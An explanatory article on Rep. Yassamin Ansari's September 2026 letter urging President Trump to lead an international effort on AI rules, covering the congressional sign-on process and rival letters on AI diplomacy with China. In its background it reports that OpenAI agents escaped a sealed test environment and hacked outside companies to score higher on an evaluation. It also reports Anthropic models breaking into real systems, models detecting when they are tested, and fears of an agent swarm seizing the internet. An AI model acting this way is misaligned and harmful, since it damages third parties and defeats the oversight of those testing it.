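# Rep. Ansari's September 2026 letter asking President Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules

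## Yassamin Ansari and the AI warnings of September 2026

On 14 September 2026, Semafor reported that House Democrats were circulating a letter from Rep. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona urging President Donald Trump to lead an international effort to set global rules for artificial intelligence. *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026) quoted from a copy Semafor had received. Six days earlier, a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, had resigned with a public warning that the technology might kill everyone, and by the weekend Anthropic's chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down.

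### Frontier models, superintelligence and what people feared from them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one spring may be well behind it by the next. A single general-purpose model can write, translate and program. If its developer connects it to other software, it can also carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and developers call a model that works this way an agent. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were all working on frontier models.

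Superintelligence, which many of those people expect to come later, is AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, though its exact definition is disputed. Fortune (2025) used a demanding definition, a system that could outperform all of humanity at most cognitive tasks, and found no consensus on when or whether anyone would build one. The article was prompted by an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calling for a moratorium. In a poll that accompanied the letter, 64% of US adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the unregulated status quo. A poll published alongside a campaign is weak evidence of how much voters care, but people were clearly discussing a ban almost a year before Ansari's letter.

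The fears about AI in 2026 were mostly of two kinds, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person directs a capable model to do harm, for instance to break into a bank's computers or to help make a dangerous pathogen. Loss of control means that the AI system does things its operators did not ask for and perhaps cannot stop. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named both kinds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which listed loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, along with serious economic disruption.

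The risk that people will misuse AI and the risk that AI will act without instructions can overlap, as they did in July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, Modal Labs and possibly other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents did this on their own to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI was measuring a skill that criminals could misuse, and its agents used that skill to attack outsiders without being told to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and the company paused its model training. About a week later Anthropic announced that its models had also broken into real computer systems during tests.

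### The employees' letter of July

Between those two disclosures, on 28 July, employees of the companies published a statement. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and by 2 August the programmer Simon Willison was reporting 1,324 signatures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Amodei both signed.

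*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, it argues, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, so society may need a way to buy time. It adds that no company or country wants to slow down alone while its rivals carry on, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools for slowing everyone together. The signatories therefore want the US government to "support an international effort" to develop these tools.

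That request is modest. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause, and Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague, possibly with Washington in mind. The government had already shown that summer that it could hold models back. Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable.

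Ansari's September request, like the employees', appealed to Washington to work through an international effort, but she wanted the United States to lead it. She also wanted it to produce a framework for AI development, while the employees had asked for tools. The similarity does not establish that she took the idea from them.

### Jacob Coxon resigns

The public alarm began on Tuesday 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

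Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure around it, but not fake. He argued that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they think a rival would otherwise move faster, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems. This last claim makes his complaint about two employers a question for governments.

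Coxon had spent three years in the industry but only four months at Anthropic. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, so he was not a whistleblower in the usual sense of exposing hidden wrongdoing. He was worried about the incentive, saying "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes it harder to learn from tests how they will behave elsewhere. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to talk up the company's value, though he did keep equity in OpenAI. He also complained of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about China, which people inside the companies could use to justify pressing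 on.

The story became harder for Anthropic to contain because colleagues who had not resigned agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, replied on X the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that although he believed Anthropic was trying its best, "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years.

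Hubinger's figure is a personal degree of belief. No one can check it against past cases, as they could a rain forecast, and another well-informed researcher could give a very different number without making any identifiable mistake. His statement about the missing plan is a different kind of evidence, because he was describing the state of work he leads.

### Congress reacts

By Friday 11 September, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described lawmakers "frantically seeking answers" while their leaders showed little urgency. Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was promoting a bipartisan bill that would require developers to build a human-activated "kill switch" into any AI system. The switch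 is meant to address loss of control and would do little about misuse. Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont said that he and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would soon introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Rep. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, the Republican partner on Lieu's bill, urged prudence and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

Sen. Ruben Gallego, who had held Ansari's House seat before her, also proposed a select committee. Lieu had privately pitched one to House Democratic leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the minority leader, had not decided whether to pursue it if Democrats won the House in November.

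One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring lawmakers such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The member still thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported the select committee, partly because it would spare the member's own staff from having to learn the subject.

The congressional calendar mattered more than the sceptics did. Republicans controlled both chambers, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers but had given no sign of a broader push to regulate AI. The House had four working days left before the election, all in the week of Monday 14 September, followed by a six-week recess. Many Democrats were already talking about AI as business for 2027. Back in June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had described Capitol Hill as frozen on AI with the midterms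 approaching, while the administration made policy through executive action. A member in the minority who wanted something to happen that autumn had few options in the House, but a letter to the president needed no hearing or floor vote. Semafor reported on Ansari's letter in the last week before the election when her colleagues would be in the Capitol together. The timing makes her choice of a letter understandable, but it doesn't establish her reasons.

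### Amodei asks for a slower pace

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, less than two days before Gold's Semafor report, which went up before five o'clock on Monday morning. Ansari may well have had a draft of her letter before she could have read the essay.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He argued that a more capable swarm of agents with the same disregard for its instructions could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller.

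Amodei also addressed the objection that he had not supported earlier proposals for a pause, which date back to 2023. He answered that researchers could not have used the extra time well then, because the models were too weak to study for the dangers of strong ones. Researchers could learn much more from current models, he argued, and another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Under the pacing he proposed, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

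Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately and on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies. The third step comes closest to Ansari's request, but it is also the one Anthropic had the least power over. On the same day, the company's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called on the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, so Anthropic was recommending both pressure on China and cooperation with it.

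Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, endorsed the call that Saturday. In *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, written for the New York Times, Isaac (2026) also named Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, as a supporter. A chief executive risks little by agreeing that everyone should slow down so long as nobody has to go first, and Berkowitz doubted that companies with so much money at stake would restrain themselves without knowing that their competitors would too.

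Critics suspected a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) conceded on 17 September that competition makes the risks worse. But he observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He also objected to the industry policing itself. That objection applies to voluntary pacing by the companies, but much less to rules that governments write, which is what Ansari was asking for.

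### Ansari before the letter

Ansari was a first-term progressive Democrat from Phoenix. She was born in 1992 to parents who had fled Iran after the Islamic Revolution, and she studied international relations at Stanford and later at Cambridge. In between, she worked at the United Nations as a senior policy adviser to Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, spending a year on the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate accord. She later held the same role under his successor, António Guterres. She sat on the Phoenix City Council from 2021 to 2024, won her congressional primary by 39 votes and entered the House in January 2025. Linking her letter about a global framework to her years at the UN would be speculation about her motives.

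Ansari had a short record on AI before September 2026. On 16 April, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Dave Min, reports that Ansari raised the Trump administration's use of AI in its war with Iran, AI's energy use and its possible effects on the climate. These concerns were some distance from superintelligence and extended causes she already supported. The day before the roundtable, she had introduced articles of impeachment against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, largely over the same war.

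Rep. Eli Crane, a Republican colleague of Ansari's from Arizona, asked the panel whether the AI race might amount to "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he did not think AI was going to kill us, though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Members also worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had recently restricted to select customers because of its apparent ability to hack banks and government agencies.

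On August 10, Ansari and 18 other House Democrats, led by Casar, wrote to Speaker Johnson to demand immediate open hearings with the heads of the biggest AI companies. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) based the demand on the summer's break-ins. They wrote that an OpenAI model had reportedly roamed the internet for days without detection, and that Anthropic had failed for months to notice three incidents of its own. They thought these might be the "canary in the coal mine" for something much worse if the models kept improving without regulation. They wanted the chief executives to answer under oath and independent experts to testify. They also raised the threat to millions of jobs.

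All of this was domestic oversight and depended on a Speaker who showed no interest in a broad effort on AI. Five weeks later, Ansari was gathering support for a letter to the president, whose defense secretary she had tried to remove in April.

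## What the letter asks and how a letter circulated in the House works

The central request in Ansari's draft was broad. As Gold quoted it, the draft asked the administration to "lead a coordinated international effort to establish a global framework" that would "guide" how people develop AI. House Democrats were still circulating the letter that Monday, so more of them could sign it and Ansari could still change the text.

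No complete text, list of signatories, sending date or White House reply had come to light by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether Ansari sent the letter. A final version may have been more specific than the request Gold quoted.

### What each phrase asks for

The draft addresses "your administration", which includes the State and Commerce Departments as well as Trump. He could have met the request by appointing a senior official to lead the effort and publicly backing that official.

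A government leads an international effort when it convenes other governments, proposes the first draft of an agreement, or accepts a limit at home before asking others to accept one. This goes further than sending a delegate to another country's summit and signing the closing statement. There was a practical case for asking the United States to lead, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all American and an agreement it did not join would have done little to constrain them. The idea had support beyond Ansari's wing of her party. Ten days later, the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) also urged the administration to lead international efforts on AI standards.

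"Coordinated" suggests that governments would settle the rules together. If each country passed its own law instead, the laws might differ, and every country would have a reason to wait for the others, which was the worry in the employees' July statement. But the word could cover anything from identical rules adopted on the same day to separate laws based on a few agreed principles.

The request is also vague about which countries to include. A pact between the United States and Britain would count as an international effort, but it would be odd to call it a global framework, especially since it would leave out China. A group of senators made a much more specific request. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they wanted a "formal agreement" between the United States and China, which specifies the partner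 and, to some extent, the form.

"Framework" is the vaguest word in the request, because governments use it both for binding law and for advice. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 is a treaty, while the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, is voluntary guidance. The Paris Agreement, on which Ansari worked at the UN, is between the two. It requires countries to submit climate targets and report on their progress, but each country chooses its own target and is not bound to meet it. Any of these could serve as a model for AI, and the known wording does not show which one Ansari preferred. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration also had a domestic AI framework, which it was keeping secret. An official could have read Ansari's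 use of the word as an invitation to extend that framework abroad, which is probably not what she meant.

Ansari asked for an effort, so an administration that tried seriously but reached no agreement would still have done what she asked. Negotiations can fail through no fault of the government that started them. This makes the request easier to grant, but also easier to satisfy with a token gesture.

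### A pause, or only standards?

Rules that "guide" the development of a technology normally assume that development will continue, so the most natural reading is that Ansari wanted common standards, such as tests that a developer must run before releasing a model. But the wording also allows a framework that includes a temporary pause or a red line, meaning a capability that the parties agree not to develop. It does not specify whether the rules would cover all AI or only frontier models.

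Ansari was much blunter seven weeks later. On 4 November, the day after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterms, she wrote on X that the party's agenda for "day 1" had to include a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of an "out of control" industry and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Tom's Hardware reported the post in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

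Ansari's later post on X doesn't show that the global framework in the letter was always meant to deliver a pause. She may have changed her mind after the letter. Or she may have wanted a ban all along and left it out of the request so that more cautious colleagues could sign, whereas she needed nobody else's agreement to post on X. The post also had a different audience. In it she told Democrats what to do with a majority they had just won, while in the letter she asked a Republican president to negotiate with other governments. Someone could hold both positions, and might well think that an American pause would last only if other countries joined it.

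### From a draft to the White House

One member of Congress drafts a sign-on letter and circulates it so that colleagues can add their names before it is sent. The member's staff usually write it, sometimes starting from an outside group's draft. A letter doesn't need the legal drafting that a bill does, and an office in a hurry can have one ready in a day.

Before circulating the letter widely, the lead member may look for a co-lead who brings expertise or a different set of allies. Casar did this in August with the letter demanding hearings on AI. His co-lead, Delia Ramirez of Illinois, was the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee for cybersecurity, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). That position made her a useful co-lead for a letter about AI agents breaking into companies' computers. It is not known whether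 Ansari had a co-lead.

The member then sends a "Dear Colleague" message. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, uses this term for official correspondence that a member, committee or officer of the House sends in bulk to other congressional offices. Members often use these messages to recruit cosponsors for a bill, and they also use them to recruit signatories for letters. The House has had an electronic system for distributing them since 2008. A typical message explains in a paragraph or two why the matter is urgent, includes the letter, names a staff member to contact and gives a deadline for signing.

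In the offices that receive the message, an aide who covers the subject reads it and recommends whether to sign. Usually the choice is yes or no. A colleague whose signature would be especially valuable can sometimes ask for a change, but the lead office then has to make sure that everyone who has already signed accepts the new version. This is one reason sign-on letters are often vague. Each additional signatory might object to a detail, but members who want a treaty and members who want a voluntary code can both sign a letter that uses a phrase like "global framework".

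Delegates, who represent places such as the District of Columbia, can sign letters even though they cannot vote on the final passage of bills. District delegate Eleanor Holmes Norton and Rep. Jasmine Crockett of Texas both signed the letter that Casar and colleagues sent in August, as well as one that Ansari led nine days later. An office that needs signatures quickly would naturally start with members who have signed letters together before, but no evidence shows that either woman signed the AI letter.

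The lead office often extends the deadline if names are still coming in. But waiting is risky, because the signatories have agreed to a text written for a particular moment. In October 2022, thirty House progressives released a letter urging President Joe Biden to pursue diplomacy over the war in Ukraine. After an uproar in their own party, Rep. Pramila Jayapal, who led the letter, withdrew it the next day. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the signatories, said she had signed on 30 June and would not have done so in October. Ansari's draft faced the same risk, since the AI news was changing almost daily and the House was about to leave for six weeks.

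Once the list of signers closes, the lead office adds the names to the final copy and sends it. A letter to the president usually goes through the White House staff who deal with Congress. The press release normally goes out the same day. On 19 August, *Ansari Demands Answers After Trump's Plane Switch* (2026), a release from Rep. Yassamin Ansari's office, announced a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about a ruse during Trump's departure from a NATO summit in Turkey. The release named the recipient and all six co-signers and quoted from the letter. Ansari sent and publicised that letter with seven names, so a short list would not by itself have stopped her from sending the one on AI.

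No comparable announcement of the AI letter is known. This is only weak evidence that it was never sent, because offices do not publicise everything they send and the House keeps no public register of members' letters. A bill gets a number and a public list of cosponsors on a government website, but a letter that stalls may leave no public trace beyond a news story. Other events can also make a letter seem less necessary. Four days after Gold's article, senior Democrats on foreign policy publicised their own appeal for AI diplomacy, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). A member who had signed that appeal might have seen less need for a second one, but there is no evidence that this affected Ansari's letter.

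### Why a reporter sees an unfinished letter

Showing a journalist the letter before the president has received it helps the office collecting signatures, because a news story advertises the letter. Aides in other offices will have seen dozens of Dear Colleague messages that week, and they can learn from an article that this one is getting attention and that its signatories will get some too. The article also attaches the lead member's name to the idea before someone else claims it. Ansari had plenty of competition by 14 September, when dozens of lawmakers were calling for action on AI.

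Sharing a letter early also helps the reporter, because outlets are more willing to cover a routine document if they have it before everyone else. Semafor labelled the story an exclusive. Outside groups also share letters this way. A coalition that included the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen gave Semafor first access to a letter on the administration's secret framework. Semafor reported the coalition's warning that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

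Early publicity can backfire. If the first headline presents a letter as a Democratic project, a Republican who might have signed quietly has a reason to stay away. The lead office also has less freedom to revise the text, since reporters will notice if the final version drops a strong phrase. And the White House gets time to prepare an answer or decide not to give one.

All of this assumes that Ansari's office wanted the story. Gold did not identify who shared the copy, and hundreds of offices may have the text once a Dear Colleague message goes out. A supporter or a colleague who disliked the letter could have passed it on. The most likely explanation is that Ansari's office wanted the story, because it led with her own request, but this is still a guess.

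### The president need not answer

A letter from members of Congress has no legal force, however many sign it. Congress makes law by passing bills, which go to the president for signature, and its committees can compel testimony or documents by issuing subpoenas under authority from their chamber. Because a letter does neither, Trump could legally have accepted, refused or ignored Ansari's request.

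In May 2017, during Trump's first term, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that individual members of Congress have no authority to conduct oversight unless a chamber or one of its committees has delegated it to them. On that view, answering a letter from a member of the minority is a courtesy. After Chuck Grassley, a senior Republican senator, objected strongly, the White House told him that July that it would try to accommodate requests from individual members, but it did not concede that it had to.

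One exception is a 1928 law that requires federal agencies to supply information on matters within the House Oversight Committee's jurisdiction if any seven of its members ask for it. Ansari sat on that committee, but members have had trouble enforcing the law in court. It also would not have helped her here, because it applies to agencies rather than the president and covers only requests for information. She was asking for a change in foreign policy.

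### What studies of congressional letters have found

Members of Congress often write to the executive branch. Devin Judge-Lord, Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer assembled 611,239 requests that legislators made to federal agencies between 2007 and 2020, or roughly 80 per member per year, for *The Effects of Shifting Priorities and Capacity on Elected Officials' Policy Work and Constituency Service*. Many of these requests concern one constituent's problem, such as a delayed benefit. The study found that legislators gave more attention to policy as they gained institutional power, for instance by becoming a committee chair, while maintaining their work for constituents. Ansari's policy letter was one of a great many letters the executive branch receives from Congress, and she had little institutional power as a new member in the minority.

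It is harder to establish whether the letters work. *Legislators as Lobbyists* (2019), by Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You, examined a federal program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The Department of Labor decides which groups of workers qualify. Ritchie and You compared its decisions with records of legislators' contacts and found that the department was more likely to reverse an earlier decision when legislators had intervened. This is good evidence that contact and success go together, but weaker evidence that the contact caused the success, because legislators may choose to press cases that already look strong. The department could also do what the legislators wanted by changing a single ruling, under a program that Congress had created.

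Kenneth Lowande's *Politicization and Responsiveness in Executive Agencies* (2019) bears more directly on Ansari's position. Lowande analyzed over 24,000 requests to 13 agencies between 2007 and 2017 and found that the agencies prioritized policy requests from members of the majority party in Congress. This advantage was weaker at agencies the president had politicized through appointments. Those agencies favored members of the president's party and were less responsive to Congress overall, and least responsive to members of the other party.

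These findings apply only partly to a letter to the president. Agencies have good reasons to keep members of Congress happy, since Congress writes their budgets and can call their officials to hearings. Much of their correspondence also goes to career civil servants, who will deal with the same committees under the next president. The White House depends less on the goodwill of any one member, and the people who run it are the president's own appointees. If Lowande is right that more political appointees mean less attention to the other party, a Democrat's letter would probably count for least at the White House, though this is an extrapolation from data on agencies.

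The size of the request matters too. Lowande measured how agencies treated requests, but a prompt reply can still be a polite refusal. Ritchie and You measured decisions, but only about particular groups of workers. Ansari wanted the administration to start a diplomatic project that could take years and would affect its policies on trade, China and American technology companies. Even an attentive White House could not have granted that in a prompt reply, and this one was hardly receptive. On the day of Gold's article, Trump attacked people demanding restrictions on AI, Edelson (2026) reported in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*.

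So the chance that the letter alone would change Trump's policy was very small, and Ansari must have known it. But members have other reasons to write. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew argued that legislators spend much of their effort on taking positions, because voters and interest groups reward them for taking the right ones even if nothing changes as a result. A public letter takes little effort. It can also help colleagues find each other before there is a bill to support, and it gives them proof that they asked for action if the president ignores the request and the danger turns out to be real.

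The midterm result improved the prospects for later letters, at least those to agencies. Democrats would hold the majority in both chambers from January 2027, and Lowande found that agencies favor members of the majority. Democrats would also be able to follow up an unanswered letter with a hearing or a subpoena.

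## The other congressional letters on AI diplomacy that month

In the ten days after Gold's article, members of Congress sent at least four other letters about the dangers of AI. One asked House leaders to pass domestic laws. The other three were about diplomacy and were prompted by Xi Jinping's upcoming state visit to Washington, where he would meet Trump on 24 September. According to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), published a week before the meeting, AI governance would probably be on the agenda, although each country saw the other as the problem.

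Ansari asked for a worldwide effort. In two of the other letters, Democrats asked the administration to begin with China, and Ansari signed one of those letters.

### Two Democratic letters about China

Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led the first letter with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, the senior Democrats on two of its subcommittees. They sent it to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 18 September. Ansari was one of 26 other Democrats who signed. The list published by the committee's Democrats also includes progressives such as Casar, moderates such as Jim Costa of California, and Ted Lieu and Dave Min. In all, about one in seven House Democrats signed.

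The letter called for a sustained dialogue with China, starting at the summit, with four aims:

- shared standards and red lines for AI safety
- a standing channel for emergencies and for reports of anomalous events
- action on the spread of advanced AI to third parties
- talks between American and Chinese researchers

The second aim was probably the easiest to achieve. An incident channel is a standing line for governments to tell each other about dangerous AI events. Suppose a Chinese company's agents escaped from a test and broke into American hospitals, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. American officials might mistake this for a Chinese state attack, and a prompt call from Beijing could stop them from retaliating. Meeks and his colleagues wrote that the two countries had "no reliable means to inform one another" of such risks. A channel would not limit anyone's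 research, but governments can share only what they know and are willing to admit, and Anthropic had been slow to notice its own incidents.

Their third aim was close to one Bessent already had. Semafor reported that after Trump's visit to China in May, Bessent said on CNBC that talks with the Chinese would focus on best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors". This made him a sensible person to write to, but it also means the letter would deserve little credit if the administration did pursue this aim.

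Red lines would be much harder to agree on. The two governments would have to name specific capabilities to ban, then apply the ban to their own companies and perhaps their own armed forces. The published excerpt from the letter gives examples of the dangers, including deadly pathogens and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but does not propose where to draw the lines.

Sen. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led 16 other Democratic senators in sending Trump a more ambitious letter on 23 September. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) named Maria Cantwell, Elizabeth Warren, Tammy Duckworth and Ben Ray Luján among the signatories, but no complete list has been found. The senators wanted Trump to personally raise AI with Xi rather than leave it to lower-level talks. Meeks and his colleagues had asked only that the administration begin a dialogue.

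The senators wanted that conversation to lead to a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use frontier models. The letter, as the Senate Commerce Committee quoted it, proposed discussing four subjects: standards for development and testing, monitoring of models, human control over autonomous systems, and "technological verification", meaning technical methods for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. The senators were also worried about military AI, since both countries were building AI into autonomous and unmanned systems.

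The senators thought safeguards in both the United States and China were too weak. In the United States, testing before a model's public release was voluntary. China reportedly required testing and registration for some AI applications, but the senators were not sure how consistently officials applied the rules. They did not want Congress or the companies to wait for diplomacy before strengthening safeguards at home.

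The 17 senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in the development of advanced AI. This was the boldest idea in any of the letters, but the senators did not lead with it. According to Targeted News Service, which carried the opening of Van Hollen's press release, his headline was about negotiating "AI guardrails", and so was Cantwell's. Journalists were more interested in the pause. Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek news site's account of an exclusive in the American outlet, put a possible freeze on AI in its headline. The senators only asked Trump to "consider" a pause, so their signatures do not show that all 17 support one.

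The senators cited the nuclear arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which included ways to verify compliance, as evidence that rivals can make a deal of this kind. The comparison shows that two governments can bargain without trusting each other, but also that such bargaining can be slow. The first strategic arms talks opened in November 1969 and produced their first agreements in May 1972, whereas the senators wrote that AI was developing too quickly for diplomacy to wait. Their letter also reached Trump only a day before the summit, when his staff had presumably settled most of the agenda.

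### Two letters with Republican signatures

The earliest of the four letters called on House leaders to act on AI immediately and was the only one that did not ask for diplomacy. Democrats Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and Don Beyer of Virginia led the group of ten House members who sent it on 16 September. Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) lists all ten. Three were Republicans: Jay Obernolte of California, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. The other Democrats were Lieu, Jacobs, Gabe Amo, Valerie Foushee and Veronica Escobar.

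The group described the summer's break-ins as "warning shots" and argued that Congress already had much of the legislation it needed. House committees had approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills, and members of both parties had been working on others that were ready for committees to consider. The group wanted the leadership to move these bills forward carefully but urgently, and asked for floor time, which was scarce so close to the election.

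Trahan and Obernolte had introduced one such bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to disclose risks, undergo independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents to the government. These are domestic rules, but diplomacy would be difficult without something like them. American officials could not warn Beijing about an escaped AI agent if the company responsible had never told them. They would also struggle to persuade China to accept outside reviews that American companies were free to refuse.

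The last letter was the most like Ansari's. On 24 September, while Trump was meeting Xi, the Problem Solvers Caucus announced that its co-chairs, Fitzpatrick and the New York Democrat Tom Suozzi, had written to the president together with the caucus's working group on AI. They urged the administration to lead international efforts to set clear standards for developing advanced AI safely and securely, and to coordinate more closely with China on safety, including testing and incident reporting. The announcement names only the two co-chairs, so Fitzpatrick is the only Republican known to have supported the letter.

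The caucus called for clear consequences for AI-enabled cyber activity against American critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, a demand apparently missing from the Democratic letters on China. These consequences could mean sanctions, criminal charges or retaliation in kind, all of which might deter a deliberate attack. But the threat could also discourage incident reporting. If a Chinese company lost control of an AI agent and it damaged an American power grid, Beijing would be less likely to admit it if an admission brought sanctions. An agreement would need to treat promptly reported accidents differently from attacks. American aviation offers a precedent, since pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes through its safety reporting system get limited protection from penalties.

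### The five requests compared

| Letter | Addressee | Partner countries | Form of agreement | Specific measures | Parties signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari, in circulation on 14 September | President Trump | Unspecified, but worldwide in aim | A "global framework" of unstated legal form | None in the known wording | Democrats were circulating it; no list of signatories |
| Trahan and Beyer, 16 September | House leaders | None | Acts of Congress | Bipartisan bills on AI oversight, security and transparency | 7 Democrats, 3 Republicans |
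| Meeks, Bera and Jacobs, 18 September | Secretaries Rubio and Bessent | China | Sustained dialogue leading to shared standards and red lines | Crisis channel, limits on spread to third parties, talks between researchers | 29 Democrats |
| Van Hollen, 23 September | President Trump | China first, many countries later | Formal agreement | Testing standards, monitoring, human control, technological verification, a mutual pause to consider | 17 Democrats |
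| Problem Solvers Caucus, 24 September | President Trump | China, as part of wider international efforts | Standards and coordination of unstated legal form | Testing, incident reporting, consequences for AI-enabled cyberattacks | Both parties; only the co-chairs named |

### Starting with China or with many countries

Van Hollen and his colleagues accepted that safety would eventually require cooperation with many countries, but wrote that this cooperation "must start with serious engagement by your administration and China". The basic reason, according to Meeks and his colleagues, is that China can develop advanced models of its own and, despite their many disagreements, the two countries are vulnerable to the same risks. A limit on frontier models that applied to both countries would cover most of the companies able to build them, and two governments can reach agreement more easily than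 190.

The senators also predicted that whatever the two countries adopted would "serve as a standard for how the technology is used worldwide". This is plausible for commercial products, because a company that has to test its model for the American and Chinese markets will probably sell the same model in Brazil. The prediction is less convincing for armies and for governments that resent rules they had no part in writing.

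The weakness of starting with China is that everything then depends on the most difficult relationship. If Xi refuses, or agrees and cheats, there may be nothing to fall back on. Bessent called the United States the "undisputed leader" in AI, and a mutual pause would tend to preserve whatever lead it had, so Xi would have reason to suspect a trick. Trump would worry that American companies would stop while Chinese ones quietly caught up. According to Semafor, even supporters of an AI channel with China were wary of trusting Beijing, and outright sceptics thought a dialogue could backfire.

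It is also unclear what Trump could have offered Xi in exchange for accepting limits. One possibility was easier access to American chips, but many senators wanted to rule that out. On the day the Van Hollen letter went out, Warren, who had signed it, appeared with Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer to demand tighter controls on chip exports to China. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that she wanted Congress to set these controls by law so that Trump could not settle them in talks with China. Her two positions are consistent, since someone can want fewer advanced chips to reach a rival and also want safety rules for the models it builds anyway. But they leave American negotiators with less to trade, and China had already complained that such controls would disrupt the global chip industry.

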